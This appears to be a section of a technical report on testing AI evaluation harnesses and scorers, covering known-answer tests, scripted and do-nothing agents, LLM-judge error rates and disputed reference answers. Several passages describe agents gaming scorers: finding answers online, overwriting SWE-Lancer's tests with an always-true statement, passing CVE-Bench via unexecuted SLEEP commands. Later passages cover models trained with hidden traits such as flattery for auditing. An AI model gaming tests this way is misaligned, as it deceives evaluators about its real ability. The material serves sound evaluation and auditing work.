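The largest change is the easiest to explain. On MLE-Bench, agents passed 34.2% of the time when they only had to beat the median entry and 13.3% when they needed a gold medal. Both figures can be correct because they measure different achievements. A pass rate is misleading only if it is reported without the requirement for passing. The τ-bench result is more troubling because both methods are meant to measure whether the agent did its job, yet they produced different rankings of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5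 Sonnet.

Masters and colleagues conclude that reporting rules matter more as tasks become longer and more complex. This is plausible because a long task gives evaluators more to decide about partial work and failed steps. But the table covers only a few benchmarks, and the rules compared differed much more in strictness for some benchmarks than for others. Requiring a gold medal would produce a very different pass rate from requiring an above-median entry, even in a simple competition.

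Errors can also arise after the harness has calculated its scores. Gilda and Gilda revised their output format 13 times in five weeks because their analysis kept needing information the harness had not saved. They warn that a script may compare results that are not comparable if the format has no version numbers.

### The test environment

An agent also needs files, servers and sometimes a network. If the evaluator sets these up incorrectly, the task may be easier or harder than its published description suggests, even if the scorer works correctly. The dead web address in CORE-Bench made one task impossible.

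In AISI's test, GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error had given the model a head start. Although the error made the task easier, the scorer was right to record 12 successes, because the model did compromise the network each time. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt, so the range was not easy for every model, but this does not show how much the head start helped GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI would need to rerun the test from the intended starting point to find out.

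Agents sometimes exploit weaknesses in an environment or a scorer. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, reported finding this behaviour in transcripts of its own past evaluations. Agents had sometimes found answers online or satisfied an automated scorer without doing the intended task. Successful exploits appeared to be relatively rare on most of its benchmarks, but attempts were much more common. CAISI searched the transcripts with a language model and had people confirm the successful exploits the model found, so it may have missed others. The scorers had counted successful exploits as ordinary successes, so nobody could have identified them from the scores alone.

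A suspicious score can also be genuine. Gilda and Gilda suspected their harness when the agents they tested kept stopping at 90.5% of the best published result. The agents stopped there because the language model always chose the same embedding model (a component that turns text into numbers), which could do no better.

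## Building a known-answer test for a harness

A tester can test an evaluation harness in the same steps as a forensic tool: write requirements, derive test assertions from them, design test cases, set the expected results, run the cases and report every difference. Test data is harder to prepare for a harness because no real model comes with a known correct score. A drive with known contents can test an imaging tool from start to finish, but most tests of a harness replace the model or keep its outputs fixed.

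### From requirement to expected result

A natural first requirement is that the harness must score answers correctly. Like NIST's draft requirement for disk imaging, "All digital data is acquired", it is too broad to test. It does not define an answer or cover a run that ends without one. These six requirements are narrow enough for a test case to refute:

| Requirement | Test assertion | Test case | Expected result |
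|---|---|---|---|
| Score the answer the model settles on | The scorer ignores option letters in the explanation | A stored reply that correctly answers B, then mentions option A | Correct |
| Keep the reference answer with its option | After shuffling, the reference letter still belongs to the same text | A scripted model finds "Mercury" among the options and returns its letter, for 20 different orders | 20 out of 20 |
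| Count failed runs as documented | A timeout counts as a failure in the headline score | 120 right answers, 70 wrong answers and 10 timeouts | 60.0%, with 10 timeouts reported |
| Send the model the whole prompt | The harness flags every prompt it shortens | One prompt exactly at the length limit and one just over it | One flag, on the longer prompt |
| Accept valid solutions | A reference solution passes its task | The reference solution for every task | Every task passes |
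| Give no credit for doing nothing | An agent that takes no action fails | A do-nothing agent on every task | No task passes |

The requirements come from the harness's documentation, the paper that introduced the benchmark, and the needs of whoever will use the score. These sources can conflict or leave gaps. If the documentation does not mention timeouts, the tester can't work out an expected result for them, and should report the omission and ask for a decision instead of guessing. The developers of an open-source harness could ask the people who already send them bug reports to do the kind of public review that NIST uses.

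The tester must work out each expected result before running the case, independently of the harness. Programmers sometimes save time by running the software once and storing its output as the expected result. A test made this way detects later changes, but if the harness already has a fault, the faulty output becomes the expected result.

The test can be faulty too, as NIST found when SafeBack seemed to copy an unreadable sector. A simple precaution is to break the harness on purpose. For example, the tester could make the scorer pick the last letter in every reply and confirm that the case with the stray option A now fails.

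NIST also distinguishes repeatability (getting the same result again on the same equipment) from reproducibility (getting it on different equipment with a different operator). A test that uses stored outputs or a scripted model should meet both standards exactly if the tester fixes the order of any shuffling. If a colleague's computer gives a different score, the result depends on something the tester has not recorded, perhaps the version of a software library.

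### Regrading stored outputs

The test that takes the least work covers only the scorer. The tester saves a few hundred outputs from earlier evaluations, and two people grade each one without seeing the harness's grade. Outputs on which they disagree need separate treatment. The rest form a reference dataset, and the scorer should return the agreed grade for every output in it.

UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* describes the commands for this in Inspect, the institute's open-source harness. A user can run a model with scoring switched off and score the log later, or score an old log again with a different scorer. By default, Inspect adds the new scores beside the old ones, so the tester can compare them item by item. The tested model does not have to run again, which saves a good deal of time and money.

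Regrading would have caught some of the faults that users found by chance. One stored image mask that marked too many pixels would have exposed the faulty IoU function in Hugging Face's Evaluate library, and one correct answer with a different final decimal place would have shown that the CORE-Bench scorer was too strict.

This test will miss faults that occur before the model produces its output. If the harness cut off the start of a prompt, the stored reply may be a poor answer to the original question. The graders and the scorer will both mark it wrong, so the test will find no disagreement. The test also depends on the log containing what the model actually returned. UK AISI's changelog for Inspect includes a fix for model inputs and outputs that could change after Inspect had logged them.

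### How many outputs to grade

A random sample of outputs supports a numerical claim about the scorer. Suppose the scorer gives a wrong grade with probability p, independently for each output. The chance that n randomly chosen outputs reveal no wrong grade is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5% and take logarithms:

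n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If a tester checks 300 random outputs and finds no wrong grade, the error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. With 3,000 outputs, the limit would be 0.1%. The figure of 299 phone messages in the forensic validation example comes from the same calculation.

The bound applies only to outputs like those in the sample. If all 300 came from one model, the scorer could have a much higher error rate on another model that phrases its answers differently. The outputs also need to be independent. Ten attempts at each of 30 questions provide less evidence than one attempt at each of 300 questions, because a scorer that misgrades one attempt at a question will probably misgrade the others.

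The bound does not apply to edge cases that the tester picks by hand, such as a reply that changes its answer halfway or a number written with a comma. These cases are not a random sample of the outputs that the harness will score, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate for those outputs. A scorer might pass 300 of them and still misgrade 5% of real outputs because of some ordinary feature that the tester overlooked. Another might fail 30 of the 300 but misgrade only one real output in 10,000. NIST selects its forensic test cases by judgment, so a clean NIST report does not support a 3/n claim either.

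Edge cases are still necessary because a random sample will often miss a rare condition. If one output in 1,000 triggers a fault, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of missing the fault. A tester should therefore keep a random set for estimating the error rate and a hand-picked set for finding faults, and report the results separately. Pooling 300 cases from each set, with no failures, would give an upper bound of 0.5% on the error rate, but that bound would be invalid because the hand-picked cases are not a random sample.

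### A scripted model on 200 items

A scripted model tests nearly the whole harness, from loading the questions to reporting the score. For a benchmark with 200 multiple-choice items, the tester might write a script that returns the right letter for 120, a wrong letter for 70, and nothing for the other 10, so that those requests time out.

If timeouts count as failures, the score is 120/200, or 60.0%. If the harness drops them, it is 120/190, or 63.2%. The tester should therefore write the expected result as "60.0%, counting timeouts as failures", not just "60.0%". Otherwise, someone who later gets 63.2% will not know whether the harness is faulty or follows a different reporting rule.

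The script should contain different numbers of right and wrong answers. With 100 of each, the score would be 50% even if the harness confused right with wrong. With 120 right answers, 70 wrong ones and 10 timeouts, that mistake gives 35.0%, and counting timeouts as correct gives 65.0%. Errors can still cancel out in the total, for instance if the harness marks one right answer wrong and one wrong answer right, so the tester should compare all 200 grades with the script. NIST similarly gives each copy of "DireWolf" its own number to identify the ones a search tool missed.

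The script should choose each reply according to the question it receives. Harnesses may shuffle the questions or send several at once, so replies returned in a fixed order could go to the wrong questions. The script can also save every prompt it receives, which lets testers compare them with the documented prompt to find missing instructions, wrong worked examples and text that the harness has cut off.

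In Inspect, the result depends on how the ten items fail and on the user's settings. The expected results below are based on UK AISI's *Handling Errors* and *setting limits*.

| What happens to the ten items | Setting | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| They reach a time limit set in Inspect | Default scoring | 60.0%, if the scorer marks them incorrect, as it nearly always does |
| The connection to the model causes an error | Default | No final score, because the run stops at the first error |
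| The connection causes an error | Tolerate errors in up to 10% of items | 63.2% |
| The connection causes an error | Score items despite errors | 60.0%, if the scorer marks the incomplete runs incorrect |
| The connection causes an error, but a second attempt gives the right answer | Retry once | 65.0% |

All these results are consistent with the documentation, so the test record has to include the settings. UK AISI warns that retries can bias a score. If a bug in an agent affects only certain kinds of question, the agent gets extra attempts at those questions and may do better on them. UK AISI advises evaluators to check afterwards whether the retried items had noticeably different results.

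Refusals need their own test cases. By default, Inspect does not treat a refusal as an error, and it scores whatever the agent had produced. If ten refusals replaced the ten timeouts, the expected score on a knowledge test would normally be 60.0%. If a user changed a setting to treat refusals as errors, and the run tolerated those errors, the score would be 63.2%. On a safety benchmark, refusing might be the right response, in which case the ten items would count as successes.

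An LLM judge can also fail. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four items: a right answer, a wrong answer, an error during scoring, and a judge's verdict that Inspect can't read. Inspect reports an accuracy of 50% because only the right and wrong answers count. It also records that it scored two items and left one unscored, and it stores the error with the item where it occurred.

Inspect's counts can still miss a failure when it runs each item more than once. Suppose it tries an item twice, and the judge marks one attempt correct but returns an unreadable verdict on the other. By default, Inspect averages the attempts before counting, so the item scores 1.0 and Inspect reports no unscored items. A tester who wants to know how often the judge fails should include such an item and check each attempt separately.

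A length limit can cut off a reply before the model has given an answer. Inspect's standard extraction rules mark an item incorrect when they find no answer, and record the reason as an invalid response format. This is fair if the model ignored its instructions, but misleading if the evaluator set the limit too low. A tester can check how the harness records a cut-off reply by scripting one that stops mid-sentence. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations*, guidance from a repository of benchmarks for Inspect, recommends checking whether the limit is reasonable by having a capable model attempt the task and measuring how many turns, tokens or seconds it needs.

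A test with a scripted model will not reveal faults in the software that runs the real one. LM Eval could have passed every scripted test while its backends still gave Llama-2-7B very different trivia scores. The script also contains only the kinds of reply its writer thought of, so some stored outputs from real models are worth adding.

### Solutions that must pass and agents that must fail

An agent benchmark has an environment and a scorer, and scripted agents can test both. A reference solution must pass, and an agent that stops without doing anything should fail. If the second agent passes, either the scorer is too lenient or the task requires no action.

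Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, recommend automatic reference solutions as part of a checklist, and used do-nothing agents in their experiments. The checklist has three parts. The first covers task validity, meaning an agent can succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. The second covers outcome validity, meaning the scorer reports success if and only if the agent succeeded. The third covers how openly the developers report the benchmark's limits.

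Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. Eight came with no acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design or implementation. The table lists four of the flaws whose effects they measured, each with a suggested known-answer test that would reveal it.

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect | Test that would reveal it |
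|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An agent passes the impossible tasks by leaving the booking unchanged | A do-nothing agent scores 38% | A do-nothing agent |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming jobs) | The agent can overwrite the benchmark's tests | An agent can score 100% without solving any task | An agent scripted to replace the tests |
| KernelBench (programs for graphics processors) | The tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | Correctness is about 31 points too high | A program that works for only one shape |
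| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release and broke 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score is 28 points too low | Reference solutions, run again regularly |

The do-nothing agent did better on τ-bench's airline tasks than an agent based on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. In the impossible tasks, a customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The scorer correctly requires the booking to stay the same, but it passes an agent that says nothing as well as one that properly refuses. The benchmark could fix this by also requiring the agent to tell the customer that the change is not allowed.

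A do-nothing agent can score above zero on some benchmarks. An agent that always answers A should score about 25% on four-option questions if the right answers are evenly spread. Inspect Evals' *Benchmark Implementation Methodology* therefore asks developers to work out what an agent could score by guessing or by returning empty replies.

SWE-Lancer requires a different kind of scripted agent, one that attacks the tests. The benchmark kept its tests in a password-protected ZIP archive, but an agent could list the contents without the password and overwrite the tests with a statement that is always true, such as 1 = 1. A reference solution and a do-nothing agent might both give the expected results despite this flaw. Only an attacking agent would reveal it, and whoever writes that agent has to think of the attack first.

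Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, in which agents exploit known weaknesses in web applications. In one attack, an agent sends a database a SLEEP command, which makes it pause, and infers information about its contents from the delay. The scorer checked only whether SLEEP appeared in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in a query, even if the database never executed it. This flaw inflated performance by 32.5%.

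Another CVE-Bench attack was meant to make the web application contact a forbidden server. In trial runs, agents passed suspiciously often because they could reach the server themselves from the same network. Blocking that route lowered their success rates by 10%. A tester could turn both discoveries into permanent test cases, in which the harness must score an unexecuted SLEEP command and a direct connection to the server as failures.

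The result of seven benchmarks in ten needs some caution because Zhu and colleagues wrote the checklist, chose which benchmarks to assess, and gave one point for each item a benchmark satisfied, regardless of the item's importance. The experiments are stronger evidence because they measure how much a flaw changes a score.

Some developers now use the checklist on their own work. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a benchmark for agents that try to improve on published machine-learning results. Its developers built each task from a human-verified reproduction and closed the shortcuts they found in trial runs. They say the main gap is the lack of a comparison with human researchers. This is a self-assessment, but it makes specific claims that outsiders can check.

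### Comparing a reference model with a published score

To test the software that runs a real model, the tester needs a reference model with fixed weights and an established score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends comparing results with published scores partly because a model may run in a degraded state. A provider may have reduced the numerical precision of the weights, for instance, or an evaluator may have formatted the prompt incorrectly.

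This check is good at revealing large faults. Small ones disappear among random differences. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, its score on 500 randomly chosen questions has a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.035

or about 3.5 points either way. If the published score comes from a different 500 questions, the margin for the difference between the scores is about 5 points. Using the same questions reduces the margin, since a model tends to get many of the same ones right each time, but some uncertainty remains if its answers vary.

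In a test with 500 outputs, a fault that wrongly fails five correct answers lowers the score by one percentage point, which a tester could easily attribute to chance. Regrading stored outputs with a rule-based scorer involves no chance, so even if only one grade changes and the score moves by just 0.2 points, the tester can see which output was affected.

*dQwen3.5* (Xue, Rout and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example. The researchers were developing diffusion language models, which can fill in text in any order instead of left to right, and had written their own evaluation harness. To check it, they tested four existing models and compared the scores with those published by the models' developers. The median difference across 18 comparisons was about two points, which they took as support for their harness.

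Two differences were much larger. Dream-7B scored 44.5% on the programming benchmark HumanEval, against a published 57.9%. Dream-Coder-7B scored 62.4% on MBPP, another set of short programming tasks, against a published 75.9%. Xue and colleagues attribute these gaps to different choices in the developers' evaluation scripts. The published MBPP score came from 378 problems, while Xue and colleagues used 500. For HumanEval, Dream-7B's developers used random sampling and a separate program to clean up the generated code. Rerunning the tests with the developers' settings would show whether these plausible explanations account for the whole of each gap.

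The smaller differences also have a pattern that the median doesn't show. On general knowledge and mathematics, all six differences were within 2.3 points, some positive and some negative. On programming, Xue and colleagues got lower scores than the developers in 10 of 12 comparisons. This could be because they used the same generation settings for every model, or because the harness has a minor fault in how it extracts or runs code.

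A known-answer test could help separate these explanations. HumanEval has 164 problems, and a scripted model that returns a correct solution to each should score 100%. If it does, the harness is less likely to have a fault in how it runs code, though it might still mishandle programs that real models write in a different form. Regrading saved outputs from the published runs would also test those forms.

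Even a harmless change can shift scores by a few points. Xue and colleagues tested 14 versions of the models on MBPP with two prompt formats, one with the benchmark's usual markers around the code and one with an ordinary Python code block. Switching to the code block changed the scores by between −1.4 and +6.2 points. A median difference of two points therefore makes a large fault unlikely on the benchmarks they compared, but a small one could easily be present.

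### What current harnesses provide

Inspect includes a scripted model, mockllm/model. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* tells contributors to use it so that their tests give the same result every time, and to simulate outside services. Inspect Evals also recommends checking the scorer and the connections between components with a simple reference solver, and testing answer extraction on unusual replies. Its methodology guide suggests recalculating a small set of scores by hand or with another implementation.

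EvalScope's *Custom Model Evaluation* also uses a scripted model, MockLLM, to show developers how to connect a new model to the EvalScope harness. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, includes Inspect's scripted model in the local test set-up for Hawk, its system for running evaluations.

These tools make a known-answer test fairly easy to run, but a developer may never run one. Inspect Evals has stopped accepting code for new benchmarks and instead keeps a register of benchmarks that developers have implemented themselves. It no longer enforces its quality checklist, which it has moved to a separate template that developers can use for self-review.

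The template's automatic checks cover matters such as code style and packaging. Inspect Evals automatically runs a test suite on the code in its own repository, but the template's checks run a developer's own tests only if the developer adds that step. Someone who picks a benchmark from the register may therefore need to read its code to find out whether it has a known-answer test and what result the developer expected.

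## Testing scorers when the right answer is disputed

A scripted model is useful only if the tester knows what score each of its replies deserves. For a multiple-choice question, the tester only has to check a letter. But competent people may disagree about how to grade legal advice or a message to someone in distress, which leaves the tester with no single expected result to compare with the harness's score.

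### From exact answers to a model's tendencies

This table ranks five kinds of evaluation, starting with the one whose ground truth is most settled.

| Kind of evaluation | What fixes the right result | What people can still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answers | A reference answer | Whether the question is clear and the reference answer correct |
| Executable tests | Running the model's code | Whether the tests accept all valid code and nothing else |
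| Expert rubrics | Experts applying written criteria | What a criterion means in a particular case |
| Judgements of harm | People weighing the likely effects of a reply | How serious a risk is, and for whom |
| Claims about a model's tendencies | A pattern across many situations | Which situations count, and whether behaviour in a test carries over to ordinary use |

When the right answer is settled, a tester can compare one program with another. In *LLM-FACETS*, Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) checked 18 of their metric implementations against standard reference libraries. They ask evaluators to report variance and bias alongside the scores of an LLM judge, which has no such reference library.

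Executable tests cover only what their writer thought of, even though their pass-or-fail results look objective. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes UTBoost, a project that added tests to SWE-bench and exposed incorrect patches that the original tests had accepted. The paper also traces errors that a benchmark's reference answers share with the program used to check them. Rerunning that program repeats the errors.

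Tendencies are the hardest case because no single reply can show whether a model has one. Someone who says a model flatters its users is generalising from graded replies to situations nobody tested. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves tests of tendencies, or "propensity evaluations", out of its guidance.

Digital forensics has a similar range. If a tester plants a photograph on a test drive, nobody can reasonably dispute that a recovery tool should find it. What the photograph means is less certain. Suppose the browser stored it automatically when the tester opened a web page, but an examiner reports that the user saved it deliberately. The tester knows from the log that this is wrong. But if the drive would look the same either way, the report would be unjustified even if it were true. The right answer is that the evidence doesn't settle the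 matter, and a scorer has to be able to accept it.

### Validating an LLM judge

The International Network advises evaluators to validate an LLM judge against human judgements on a representative sample. To validate a judge that grades medical replies, an evaluator might sample 300 replies from several models and ask three doctors to pass or fail each one. The doctors should not see the judge's grades, one another's grades or the names of the models.

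The evaluator first measures how well the doctors agree with each other. The plain percentage of agreement can mislead. If two graders each passed 90% of the replies at random, they would still agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

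*CheckerBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can write programs that search code for bugs, gives enough detail to follow the calculation. Its developers compared Claude Opus 5's verdicts with the majority view of three human annotators on 600 yes-or-no decisions. The judge and the humans agreed on 556, or 92.67%. The judge said yes 334 times and the humans 332 times, so chance agreement is

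(334/600 × 332/600) + (266/600 × 268/600) ≈ 0.506

and κ = (0.9267 − 0.506) / (1 − 0.506) ≈ 0.85. The 600 decisions came in six sets of 100, and calculating kappa for each set separately gives values from 0.76 to 0.86. A pooled figure can therefore hide a weaker result on one kind of decision.

Agreement between the experts gives a practical ceiling for a scorer's kappa, though no single value is good enough for every purpose. *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, had two reviewers and an LLM judge make the same 200 grading decisions. The reviewers' kappa with each other was 0.82. The judge's was 0.69 with one reviewer and 0.64 with the other, so it could not yet serve as a third reviewer.

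Kappa also doesn't show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. For that, the evaluator needs to count false passes (wrong answers that the judge accepts) and false fails (right answers that it rejects). *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports such a count for GPT-4o's answers to legal questions:

| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: correct** | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| **Judge: incorrect** | 10.8% | 27.1% |

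The judge wrongly failed 10.8 of every 72.0 correct answers, a false-fail rate of 15.0%, and wrongly passed 0.9 of every 28.0 incorrect ones, a false-pass rate of 3.2%. It agreed with the human raters on 88.3% of answers overall, but its verdicts would have put accuracy at 62.1%, compared with 72.0% from the humans' verdicts. It tended to reject answers that were consistent with the facts but lacked detail. The human raters were two members of the research team who could see the official answers and agreed closely with each other (κ = 0.88).

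Judgements of harm are more uneven. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compares three LLM judges with a human consensus on replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. Kappa was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. A majority vote of the three reached 0.74, no better than Gemini alone. Agreement on individual criteria varied far more, from 0.97 for "No Referral" to 0.34 for "Embellishes". A reader can check fairly easily whether a reply refers someone for help, whereas embellishment is a matter of interpretation. Reporting only the overall figure would hide that the judge was unreliable on one of the harms it was supposed to detect.

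The evaluator should also validate the label that goes into the score, not just the steps behind it. If a label depends on three independent decisions and the judge gets each right 95% of the time, all three will be right only 86% of the time. For this reason, *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) had six raters check the final labels. Two of the raters were AI models, and the paper reported agreement with them separately from agreement with the four humans.

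### What a judge's mistakes do to a score

Let p be the model's true pass rate, a the judge's false-pass rate and b its false-fail rate. The judge passes a share 1 − b of the replies that deserve to pass, and a share a of those that don't. The observed pass rate is therefore

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

If p = 0.60, a = 0.02 and b = 0.10, the score is 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.02 = 0.548. This is 5.2 percentage points too low, even though the judge grades 93.2% of replies correctly.

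The same judge can overstate a weaker model's pass rate. If the true rate were 5%, the observed rate would be 6.4%, because the model produces few right answers for the judge to reject and many wrong ones for it to accept. The two kinds of mistake cancel only when p = a/(a + b), about 17% here.

When the error rates are the same for every model, the judge multiplies the true gap between any two models by 1 − a − b, here 0.88. False passes and false fails have the same effect on the gap. This is a reason to doubt a remark in *BLUEX v2*, whose judge was slightly lenient, that erring toward leniency is better for ranking models. On a safety test, where a pass means the reply is safe, false passes are usually the more serious mistake.

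Rearranging the formula gives a correction:

p = (observed rate − a) / (1 − a − b)

With the figures above, (0.548 − 0.02) / 0.88 = 0.60. Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges and adds a confidence interval. The interval must allow for uncertainty in a and b as well as in the score, because evaluators estimate both rates from a limited number of human labels. In one of the paper's examples, the judge has a false-pass rate of 30% and a false-fail rate of 10%, and passes 30% of the replies. Getting an interval narrower than ten points takes about 200 labelled examples, however many replies the judge grades.

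An evaluator with 200 human labels could skip the judge and estimate the pass rate from the labels alone. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches for seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies. Human labels alone gave the more precise estimate for all seven. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the corrected judge did better.

The correction fails when a judge's error rates differ between models. Suppose model A has the pass rate and error rates above. Model B is better, with a true pass rate of 64%, but it phrases its answers unusually, so the judge fails 20% of the correct ones.

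| | True pass rate | Observed | Corrected with A's error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60.0% | 54.8% | 60.0% |
| Model B | 64.0% | 51.9% | 56.7% |

The judge ranks the models in the wrong order, and the correction makes the false gap slightly wider.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much worse case with real models. On the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. With Mistral Large as the judge, the uncorrected scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with shared error rates put it 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 49.3 points. The value of 1 − a − b for Gemma's answers was only 0.09, so the judge hardly distinguished the right ones from the wrong ones. Dividing by such a small number magnifies any error in a or b.

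Estimating the error rates for each model separately removed the false certainty but left an interval from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead. A different method, PPI++, starts with human grades of each model's replies and uses the judge to refine them. It put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. Fiedler advises evaluators to report both error rates for every model they compare and to make weaker claims when the judge is poor. An evaluator who adds a new model to a comparison should have people label some of its replies too, because the judge's error rates on the older models may not hold for the new one.

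### When the reference answer is wrong

Human labels and reference answers can be wrong, even in subjects with exact answers. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review apparent failures on six physics benchmarks. Of 308 errors, they attributed 194 to the benchmark, 95 to the scorer and only 19 to the model.

In a typical scorer error, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) and the reference answer was √6P/18. These are equal, but the scorer compared the form of the expressions and gave zero. A typical benchmark error was a question that asked for an energy to three decimal places without defining the units of spin. Two common conventions give answers that differ by a factor of four, so the question had no single right answer until a reviewer added the definition.

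Ansari and colleagues dropped the faulty questions from four of the benchmarks and repaired them where possible in the other two. The corrected scores are much higher, but the evidence is stronger for some benchmarks than for others. In the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions, GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47.3% on 202 questions to 78.7% on the 116 that remained. The reviewers had checked only questions that the model had failed on every attempt in a separate run. Dropping 86 questions on which a model scored zero would raise 47.3% to 82.3% without changing any grades, so the rise is little evidence of the model's ability on the remaining questions. Dropping a question with no valid answer is still right, but the reviewers had no chance to find false passes, such as a wrong answer that matched a wrong reference.

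CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, gives a fairer comparison because the reviewers examined all 50 questions, whether or not the model had answered them correctly. They repaired 29 and dropped one. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same scorer before and after. Some uncertainty remains because the repairs relied on expert judgement, and reviewers who can see a model's fluent answer may be more inclined to find fault with the question.

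As with CORE-Bench, an audit that starts from failures tends to raise scores, so an auditor should also review a random sample of the answers the scorer accepted.

Statistics can help decide where to use scarce expert time. Item response theory estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. If strong models miss a question that weaker ones get right, the reference answer may be wrong. Land (2026) used this approach in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* to flag suspicious items, and 81% of them proved to be mislabelled or subjective, against 3% of the rest. Some of the errors had come unchanged from older datasets. Developers often build new benchmarks from existing ones, so correcting an error in the original leaves it in the copies.

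Land also noticed that one reward model (a model that scores outputs during training) agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, while similar models did so 38% of the time. The first model may have learned the benchmark's answers, including the wrong ones. Known wrong labels can therefore be used to check for contamination, if someone keeps a record of them after correcting the benchmark.

### When the experts disagree

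Experts will still disagree on some items even after a careful review. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports that agreement between LLM judges and experts ranged from 66% to 96% across 13 studies. In one study, the same grades from an LLM judge would be 83% correct if they had to match at least one expert, but only 51% correct if they had to match the majority.

Evaluators should exclude disputed items from a known-answer test of the harness, so that a mismatch points to a fault in the software or the judge. A judge that does well on the clear items may still do badly on the disputed ones, so evaluators need to report how many items they excluded. HLE-Verified, a revision of Humanity's Last Exam, keeps its uncertain items separate from the verified and revised ones.

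Excluding an item is wasteful if the experts agree that nobody could answer it. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) suggests changing the reference answer of such items to "N/A" and telling models that abstaining is sometimes correct. The item then tests whether a model, like the examiner who can't tell how a photograph reached the drive, recognises that it lacks the information to answer.

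Another option is to keep the spread of the experts' labels, but that spread depends on how the evaluator asks for them. Suppose ten experts grade a blunt reply about alcohol. Four consider it acceptable, and six think either grade would be reasonable. If those six have to choose and all pick "harmful", the majority label is "harmful", even though none of the ten thinks the reply is clearly harmful. The evaluator would then count a false pass against a judge that labels the reply acceptable.

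*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking each rater to mark every grade that could reasonably apply. This separates experts who hold opposite views from experts who see the case as borderline. The final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Evaluators who chose a judge by its agreement with raters forced to pick a single grade could choose one that performed as much as 31% worse than the judge chosen by the new method. That figure depends on accepting the paper's measure of performance, but it shows that the form of the question can change which judge looks best.

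A published result is often clearest when it reports the score on agreed replies separately. Suppose experts agree on 160 of 200 replies and pass 120 of those. The model scores 75% on the agreed replies and between 60% and 80% on all 200, depending on how the other 40 are resolved. A reader who sees all three figures can tell whether the dispute matters. The model would meet a safety rule requiring 50% however the dispute was resolved, but whether it met a rule requiring 70% would depend on whose view of harm the evaluator had adopted.

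### Models with a planted trait

Researchers can train a model to have a particular trait, which gives them ground truth about its tendencies, and then test whether an auditor finds the trait. Such a model, called a model organism, is the nearest equivalent to a drive with a planted file.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 of these models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 traits, such as flattery or deferring too readily to users. They gave an AI investigator various tools and let it question each model, then make ten guesses about the trait. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which generated many different passages for the model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Another, which adjusted the model's internal signals in a direction associated with honesty, lowered it to 22.3%.

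Nobody could have discovered that the last tool made audits worse, or estimated how often the investigator missed something, without models whose traits were known. An audit of an ordinary model can't show either, because if it finds nothing, there may have been nothing to find.

Testers still have to confirm that the trait is there. Sheshadri and colleagues found that every model in their main set showed its trait more strongly than the original model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applies a stricter standard to 13 of the AuditBench models. The trait had to appear in more than half of the replies to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than in an ordinary model. Only seven met it. If an auditor finds nothing in one of the other six, the fault may lie with the test material.

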